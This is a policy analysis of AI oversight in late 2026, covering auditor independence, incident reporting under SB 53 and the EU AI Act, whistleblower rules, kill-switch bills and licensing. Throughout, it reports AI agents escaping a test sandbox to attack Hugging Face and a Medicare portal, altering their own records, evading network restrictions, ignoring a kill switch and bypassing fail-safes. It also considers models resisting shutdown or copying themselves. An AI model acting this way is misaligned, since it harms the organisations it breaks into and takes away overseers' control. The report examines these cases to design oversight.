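| Developer hires any auditor | Developer | Quick, and easy to combine with technical help | The auditor depends on the developer for money and access |
| Developer hires a licensed auditor | Developer, from the state's list | The state can remove incompetent or biased auditors | The developer can still pick the most lenient one |
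| State assigns the auditor | Officials | Leniency brings the auditor no new business | Officials need expertise and enough auditors to assign |

### California's and Illinois's audit laws

No California law yet requires an audit of a frontier model. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. In September 2026, the state instead adopted two laws about auditors.

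SB 813 sets up a scheme in which the state's Government Operations Agency designates qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author.

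Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to seek approval. One would have made certification a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage, and a later one would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Fewer developers may volunteer, but they also have less to gain from a lenient certificate.

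AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from auditing their own work, and bars people from auditing a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. Auditors must report what they couldn't examine and where they lacked access. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the audit ends. Auditors must give their report to the company, but the law doesn't require them to publish it.

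BSA, a software trade association, called the SB 813 scheme premature and argued that the bill did too little to ensure that auditors are competent and credible. The second objection is fair, since the law leaves the details to the agency. Governor Newsom has since shortened the agency's deadlines, so it must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

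Those dates could also help Illinois, where large developers will need annual independent audits from 2028. How useful these audits are will depend heavily on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether the developer in the earlier example followed its framework would approve a threshold of 70% as readily as one of 60%.

Checking compliance is still worthwhile, because little is known about how well developers keep their commitments. The closest study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on promises from 2023, not on their safety frameworks. The average score was a little over half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. The study used public information, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it did not disclose, which an auditor with internal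 access could check.

### California's November proposals

Recommendations from the expert panel that reported to Newsom in November 2026 would close much of this gap. The panel wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. A developer could then no longer pass its audit by choosing a lenient threshold and keeping to it. The panel also recommended licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them, CalMatters reported.

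Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, because the auditors want to keep working with them. This pressure would remain if the state paid the fees but the developer still decided what an auditor could see. Britain's AISI is publicly funded but reportedly didn't get access to Mythos 5.1, so auditors assigned by the state would also need a legal right of access.

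Anthropic has proposed terms that would partly achieve this. In 2024, the company thought it was too early to set the standards for outside testing. By June 2026, its chief executive was calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and comparing AI models to aircraft. Under its proposal, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and use the developer's most capable models. They would also publish a review and could criticise the developer's conduct, as long as they protected confidential information. The public would learn much more from this than from a report that goes only to the company, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

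A yearly audit may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than seven weeks after their first known escape to the internet. Newsom's order had asked the experts to consider placing auditors permanently inside developers' laboratories, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). An auditor on site could have asked in June why agents had administrator rights over an internal service. But auditors who work alongside a team for years may come to share its views. American nuclear regulators, who station inspectors at power plants, limit this risk by normally moving them within seven years.

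Continuous testing and resident auditing both require people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer. Such people are scarce, and developers can usually pay them more than auditors can. If California required audits before there were enough qualified people, the work might go to firms that can check documents but can't test an agent's sandbox.

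## Incident reporting and independent investigation

Tests and audits are meant to catch failures before they happen, but they will miss some. Incident reporting is a way to learn from those. It reduces risk only if someone notices the event, the company reports it, an investigator finds the cause, and other companies change what they do.

Suppose each of the four steps succeeds half the time. Then one in 16 dangerous events leads to a change at other companies. A law that made companies report every event they noticed would double this to one in 8. It couldn't do more by itself, because half of the events would still go unnoticed.

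In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an unclear procedure, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United understood what had gone wrong and warned its own pilots, but had no regular way to tell other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

### How aviation divides the work

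U.S. airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. Reporting is compulsory because the people who know most about an accident often have the most to lose by discussing it.

Accidents are too rare to reveal most hazards, so aviation also collects reports of near misses. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA moved the system to the space agency NASA. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

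The NTSB is separate from the FAA because the FAA's own rules or controllers may have contributed to an accident. The Board can demand records and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. The government has to reply to the Board's recommendations but may reject them.

A joint government and industry team estimated that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Reporting can't account for all of that fall, since airlines also got better aircraft and cockpit warnings. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) offers more specific evidence. Using data from 1990 to 2007, it found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.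 AI developers could likewise fail to learn from early signs of trouble, which may be as undramatic as agents leaving each other notes.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI incidents can be harder to detect than plane crashes, since an agent can break into a company's systems without the company or the agent's developer knowing. Reports are also harder to keep anonymous than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report. A major NTSB investigation usually takes a year or more, and by then a developer may have replaced the model involved. Criminals can also learn from a public account of how an agent got out of its sandbox.

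Unlike air crash investigators, people investigating an AI failure can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times to see what triggers the failure. But they need access to the model and its records, and the developer currently usually decides how much access they get.

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that the company let the investigators examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not why OpenAI let the tests continue after the early warnings, which the NTSB would have regarded as a central question.

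Without compulsory findings, researchers have to infer causes from public accounts. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, had experts label the goals, methods and technical failures in 41 incidents. The experts could mark only 49% of their labels as "known" and marked the rest as "potential".

### Which events developers must report

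California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report critical safety incidents. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and the definition on FindLaw, there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm
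- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke deception

Developers must therefore report a loss of control that injures one person, but they probably don't have to report an agent that copies a million medical records without hurting anyone. If 1 in 500 break-ins led to deaths, developers could expect to have no duty to report the other 499, apart from any that met the deception test. People who work in aviation safety try hardest to collect near misses like these.

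Late changes to the bill partly caused the gap. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that amendments had limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

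California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) considers that breach outside the scope of SB 53. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That view is somewhat debatable under the law's deception category, because some agents altered their own records and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the investigators found no sign that the agents meant to fool OpenAI's staff.

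In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific reporting deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, if the Code covers internal research models at all.

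| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
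| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| Proposal by California's expert panel, November 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 48 hours |

The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk uses such as hiring, with a general limit of 15 days and shorter limits for incidents involving deaths or critical infrastructure. All the deadlines now in law or in the Code start when the developer learns of the event or of its model's part in it. SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only while danger is imminent, so a developer has 15 days to report a death if nobody else is in imminent danger.

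California's panel also wants developers to report more kinds of incidents, according to CalMatters. That would probably matter more than the shorter deadline, because Cal OES would have considered the Hugging Face breach exempt even if SB 53 had already set a 48-hour limit in July.

### Who reads the reports

Under SB 53, 24-hour warnings go to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, and all other reports go to Cal OES. The law's text on Counsel Stack requires the office to review developers' reports and lets it review reports from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) notes that these recipients may get redacted copies. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests and will see only an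 annual summary with anonymous, combined figures.

California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI had suggested more openness, through a public registry of incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Secrecy protects security details, but it also weakens the last of the four steps. A rival developer can't fix a flaw if all it can read is that there were "four incidents involving internal use". Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share some information about threats and flaws with each other, but outsiders can't check how much they share. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI described formal plans for responding to incidents, but that the institute found no information on a reporting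 framework at Google DeepMind.

The number of reports that developers filed in 2026 is not public. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether any reports had come in. He gave no number, according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, that the OpenAI breach had not met the threshold, and that the companies had disclosed their incidents voluntarily.

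Snow added that Cal OES had briefed developers on their duties after the breaches and was still writing procedures for handling reports, seven months after the law took effect. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A low count in January would be hard to interpret, because it could mean few incidents, a narrow definition or poor compliance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

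### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

SB 53 would not have helped Australia. The access doesn't appear to fit any of the law's four categories, and developers report to Californian officials without having to notify an organisation whose systems their agent entered. The table shows what different deadlines for notifying the victim would have achieved. The result depends on when in August OpenAI made the discovery, so the table gives both extremes.

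| Deadline after discovery | Latest notice if discovered on 1 August | Latest notice if discovered on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August, day 45 | 1 September, day 75 |
| 48 hours | 3 August, day 46 | 2 September, day 76 |
| 15 days | 16 August, day 59 | 15 September, day 89 |
| What happened | 10 September, day 84 | 10 September, day 84 |

A 48-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 8 to 38 days. A 15-day deadline would have made no difference if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August. Even an instant report would have come at least 44 days after the agent got in, because most or all of that delay happened before OpenAI knew about the access. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53's limit as 15 days "of the incident", but the law counts from discovery, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report an incident.

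Legislators could instead count the reporting deadline from the event. With a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have been in breach on 18 July without knowing it. That would give developers a strong reason to look harder, but a developer that found an old break-in would already have broken the law and might prefer not to report it. A duty to search is probably better. If OpenAI had been required to check its agents' records every 30 days, and the check had caught the access, it would have known by 18 July.

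OpenAI now supports such a duty. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" means the requirement would also cover near misses.

### What incident databases can show

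Since official reports are secret, researchers mostly rely on databases of news stories. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 articles from three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to find actions that people had taken in response to the incidents. It found such actions in 6,893 articles (71%) and sorted them under 32 labels, with up to five for each incident. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen results by hand.

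The model assigned 23,994 labels, about 40% of them for kinds of response missing from an earlier MIT list compiled from published frameworks. The additions include switching off a feature, court orders, compensation, and a category called "Avoidance & Denial", in which a company rejects responsibility or says that it followed the rules. The study is good evidence that real responses are more varied than those in the frameworks.

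The study records what companies did but not whether the problem came back, so despite its title it can't show what works. Some of the actions are only public statements. For disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, for example, the extracted list includes an apology and YouTube's assurance that it removes such content quickly. The sample also consists of articles, so an incident covered in 50 articles can count far more than one covered in a single article. Changing the instructions to GPT-5-mini moved the share of each label by only 1 to 3%, but the labels could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake consistently.

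The databases also miss failures that journalists don't hear about. Suppose there are 100 failures in public products and 900 in developers' internal systems, and the press covers half of the public failures but only 1% of the internal ones. A database would contain 50 public failures and 9 internal ones. A reader would conclude that 85% of failures happen in public products, when the true share is 10%. Databases are useful for collecting examples of how AI fails, but regulators can't use them to measure how often it fails.

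### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that the company hasn't reported. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and lets those employees sue. According to National Law Review, "covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds messages between agents while restarting a crashed server may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal, but much dangerous behaviour by a model breaks no law.

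The late amendments also removed protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises such changes for weakening safeguards that the law's supporters advertise. Contractors can be important witnesses. For example, staff at the contractor that supplied Anthropic's test environment could have been the first to realise that the tests had an internet connection. The November panel recommended protecting contractors and former employees.

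Whistleblowers are a backstop for reporting, the second of the four steps. But they can't disclose what nobody in the company has noticed, and few people will risk their careers over an event that looks minor at the time.

### Legal exposure and candour

A developer that reports an incident gives others evidence to use against it. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but gives the developer no immunity, and the Attorney General, who may handle the reports, can also sue the developer. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on facts that OpenAI itself disclosed. Other developers may conclude that writing less down is safer.

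The penalty for failing to report an incident may be too small to outweigh the legal risk of reporting it. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the state has a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, or $1 million under the $10 million maximum in an earlier draft. If a report adds even a 1% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, its expected cost is $5 million. A company caught hiding an incident would also lose trust and might face harsher treatment in court, which strengthens the incentive to report, though probably not for minor events.

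Evidence from Danish air traffic control suggests that legal protection can make people more willing to report mistakes. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made reports of near misses confidential and protected people who promptly reported their own mistakes, while making it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers became much more candid, but air traffic did not necessarily become safer. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake also has different reasons not to report than an individual controller does.

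A similar scheme for AI would keep reports compulsory when someone has been harmed, and regulators could use them. Reports of near misses would be confidential and go to a body with no power to punish. Protecting developers in this way weakens the deterrent effect of liability. American aviation law limits this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages while letting victims use the underlying facts. An AI version could let a hospital sue over a break-in by an AI agent using evidence from its own computers and the agent's records, but not the developer's confidential report. The hospital could sue only if it knew about the break-in, so the scheme would also have to require that victims be told.

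## Powers to stop a system or slow development

Incident reports usually arrive too late to stop the harm they describe. An emergency shutdown power gives a public authority the legal power to order a developer to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system, with the aim of stopping harm that is under way or about to begin. In 2026, two members of Congress, the developer Anthropic and California's government each proposed such a power. Other proposals would act earlier by limiting how fast developers can build stronger models.

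### What switching off a model involves

A popular model runs as many identical copies in data centres, and cloud companies own some of those data centres. To switch the model off, the developer has to stop inference (the computing that produces a model's answers) at every site and end any ongoing training. The model's own agents must also have no access to the controls. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch, bypassed several fail-safes and kept running until people stopped it manually.

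Whatever the agents started may continue after the model stops. In the invented blackout, the power lines the grid agent had disconnected would stay disconnected, and commands it had scheduled for midnight would still run. The electricity company would also have to cancel the agent's passwords, in case it had left behind a program that was using them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that developers plan shutdowns in advance with their cloud companies, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Outside testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Regular tests matter because a long procedure can fail at many points. If a shutdown takes 20 steps and each independently works 98% of the time, all 20 will work only about two-thirds of the time.

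A developer can't switch off copies it doesn't control. If it has released a model's weights openly, the government can order it to stop offering the download and order large cloud companies to stop hosting the model. But someone who has already saved a copy can keep using it on a private computer. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. For an open model, the government therefore has to act before release or rely on other defences, such as DNA screening.

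Hospitals and businesses that depend on a model need a replacement if it is shut down. They could go back to an earlier version, but that version may have the same flaw. A different developer's model avoids some shared flaws, but they can switch to it only if staff have already connected and tested it.

### The cost of a wrongful shutdown

Shutting down a widely used model would deliberately cause a common-mode failure. If ten hospitals used the model to sort emergency patients, all ten would lose it at once. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about business continuity. If the danger turned out to be a false alarm, the shutdown would cause the only serious harm.

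If switching off a popular model cost its users $2 billion a day, a week-long shutdown would cost $14 billion. Suppose officials think the model may be about to cause a $500 billion catastrophe, and that the shutdown would have a 50% chance of preventing it. The order would then be worth giving if the threat had at least a 5.6% chance of being real. Disabling only the model's ability to run code, at a tenth of the cost and with half the chance of success, would be worthwhile if the threat had at least a 1.1% chance of being real.

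Officials can act on weaker evidence when they have a narrower measure available. California's report calls for the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires any order to be proportionate and directs officials to consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving services that depend on it to a backup.

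### Three American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 in July. Anthropic's draft is private, but the law firm Baker Botts described its main terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The coverage shown for Anthropic's draft comes from the policy framework the company published in June. California's proposal is a recommendation to legislators and is less detailed than the two bills.

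| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred: unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, or loss of control | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | Strong evidence that a catastrophe is about to happen or that people could well lose control of the model, when the developer can't or won't contain the danger |
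| Decision-maker | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Department of Commerce asks | State officials |
| Covered systems | Those that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Very large models, if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Advanced models from major developers |
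| Court review | After the order; a company has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court | Before any order | After the order, which applies immediately; a developer can ask a court to suspend it |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Not public | Left to legislation |

The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary act only after an incident has happened. This limits the response to misuse more than the response to loss of control, because an agent that interferes with its own shutdown counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. If a model was helping someone prepare a pathogen, the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died, unless a model ignoring its developer's instructions also counted as a loss of control.

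Anthropic's draft and California's report would let the government act on a risk, but the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a loss of more than $1 billion was imminent. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. The outside evaluators who review each developer would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, which is about as long as the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted. American federal judges can issue a temporary order on the same day without hearing the other side, but collecting enough evidence to satisfy the judge would probably take longer.

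The penalty in the Kill Switch Act may also be too small for the richest companies. A developer with revenue above $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so its revenue would still exceed the penalty if it defied an order. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order, which is a stronger threat.

### Whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered Hugging Face

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that they announced it with the support of several AI safety groups. But the bill might not have covered that attack, perhaps because it was drafted before the disclosure. The version on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

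Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked. The government could argue that the test ended when they left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

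The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. That condition would exclude the research model that most of the agents ran on, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, so it alone would not have excluded the whole attack.

Legislators had a good reason to exempt tests. Researchers try to get models to resist shutdown, and without an exemption every successful experiment could become a reportable incident. The exemption could end once a test affects the computers of someone who hasn't agreed to take part. Researchers could then keep experimenting inside their own networks, and the Secretary could act on a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

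Even a better-worded power would probably have changed little in July. OpenAI stopped its agents after an alert led staff to them, and the government couldn't have ordered an earlier stop because it didn't know whose agents they were. A shutdown power is more useful against a developer that knows about a danger and continues anyway.

### The EU's power over market access

The European Union already has a related power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, equal to 30 days of the highest penalty in the Kill Switch Act.

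The Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company, so the procedure is better suited to a risk that develops over weeks than to an attack in progress. Losing the European market wouldn't stop a model from running in California, although the lost sales would give its developer a strong reason to fix it. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release, though Apollo Research partly disputes this. If he is right, the Commission's power covers commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol but not research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

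### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The EU's power is the only one of the four in force. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists cosponsors from both parties, including the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, who joined in September. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

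Anthropic had shared its draft with members of Congress by early November. The draft competes with several other bills, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas would become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for several measures but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, with Democrats in control of Congress and a Republican in the White House.

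California Governor Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. That is unlikely because the new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). Newsom now plans an executive order that would let state agencies start preparing before any bill passes. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

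### Abuse of emergency powers

An official with the legal power to switch off a company's main product can also threaten to use it. A president might threaten a developer that had refused a military contract or that competed with a political ally's company. Presidents already intervene in the industry without this power. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trump directly lobbied the board of the chipmaker Nvidia that November to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

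The Kill Switch Act offers limited protection against abuse. The Secretary must explain each order to Congress. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, and it fails if he doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force while the request is pending and has no expiry date. California's report would require officials to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every case afterwards.

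Anthropic's draft gives the most protection, because a judge would have to approve an order first and no other federal agency could suspend a model. It would also make Anthropic harder to stop, which is a reason to examine the draft's high damage threshold carefully. A law could provide both speed and independent review by letting an order take effect immediately but lapse after three days unless a judge extended it. Under that rule, an unjustified order against the popular model in the earlier example would cost about $6 billion instead of $14 billion, and officials would still have three days to stop an attack.

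### Licences and bans

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before it trained or released a frontier model. American companies already need a licence to run a nuclear plant and government approval to sell a new drug. In Senate testimony in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an agency to license the most capable AI. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, and officials can withdraw a licence later. Unlike a shutdown order, licensing can prevent the release of a dangerous open model.

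A licensing office needs a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that evaluation methods, measures for loss of control and a system of certified assessors did not exist yet, and that building them would take years. Without them, officials might approve models because their paperwork is good or refuse them out of caution. Officials could start by basing licences on what an inspector can check today, such as whether a data centre protects its model weights and whether agents being tested can reach the internet.

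Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to go further and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Tom's Hardware reports that his proposal includes a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops it. With a ban, lawmakers don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they still need a test for when a model is superintelligent. Models already do better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a prosecutor and a developer could easily disagree about whether a model met the definition.

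### California's cap on AI that designs its successor

California's report focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Abilities could then grow faster than people can test them. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state could cap such work if it created a material risk of catastrophe.

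The report does not recommend imposing a cap immediately. A cap needs a clear definition of the work it limits, and the disclosures would show officials what developers are doing before they have to write that definition and choose a number. The campaign group AI Special Session disagrees with waiting, because it expects AI to move faster than government and thinks a cap imposed only once the danger is clear may come too late.

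A cap on computing power can also easily become ineffective. A developer with 100,000 chips might be allowed to use only 10,000 of them for AI agents that do research. If the agents came to need half as much computing power for the same work, the developer could double its automated research without breaking the rule. It could also reclassify some of the work, such as by counting an agent that writes training code as an ordinary office tool. Officials would need to inspect what the agents do as well as how many chips they use, and lower the cap as methods improve.

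In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is taking a milder approach by rewriting the FRONTIER Act to include disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. In California, State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, which CalMatters calls the first of its kind.

### Company pauses and Amodei's proposal

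Developers also stopped some work themselves in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, after another agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company would decide when to end the pause. By late November, it had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

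These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work quickly when it wants to. But they are weak evidence that companies would accept a long delay, because each pause followed an incident and ended once the company was satisfied with its own repairs.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to ask the industry to slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up (summarised in Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed with him. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's proposal, but Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

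The companies' releases since then show little sign of a slowdown. Besides OpenAI's two models, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google released two models in the autumn, Zvi reports. Companies may be holding back stronger models, but outsiders can't tell without a shared measure of pace. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* records a less flattering explanation, that companies are calling for a slowdown because they want relief from the enormous cost of a race none of them can win. They could have both motives, and a slowdown could reduce risk whatever the motive.

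### What a general slowdown would cost

A delay does harm even if every benefit eventually arrives. Suppose a better model would help researchers find a cancer drug six months sooner. If that model is delayed, the patients who die during those six months never benefit from the drug.

Whether a general slowdown is worth its cost depends mostly on the size of the catastrophe it would prevent. If new models are worth $200 billion a year to society, a six-month delay costs about $100 billion. To justify that cost, the delay would have to lower the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which is hardly plausible. A reduction of 0.8 percentage points would be enough for a catastrophe that kills a million people, a loss of about $13 trillion at the value the US government places on preventing a death.

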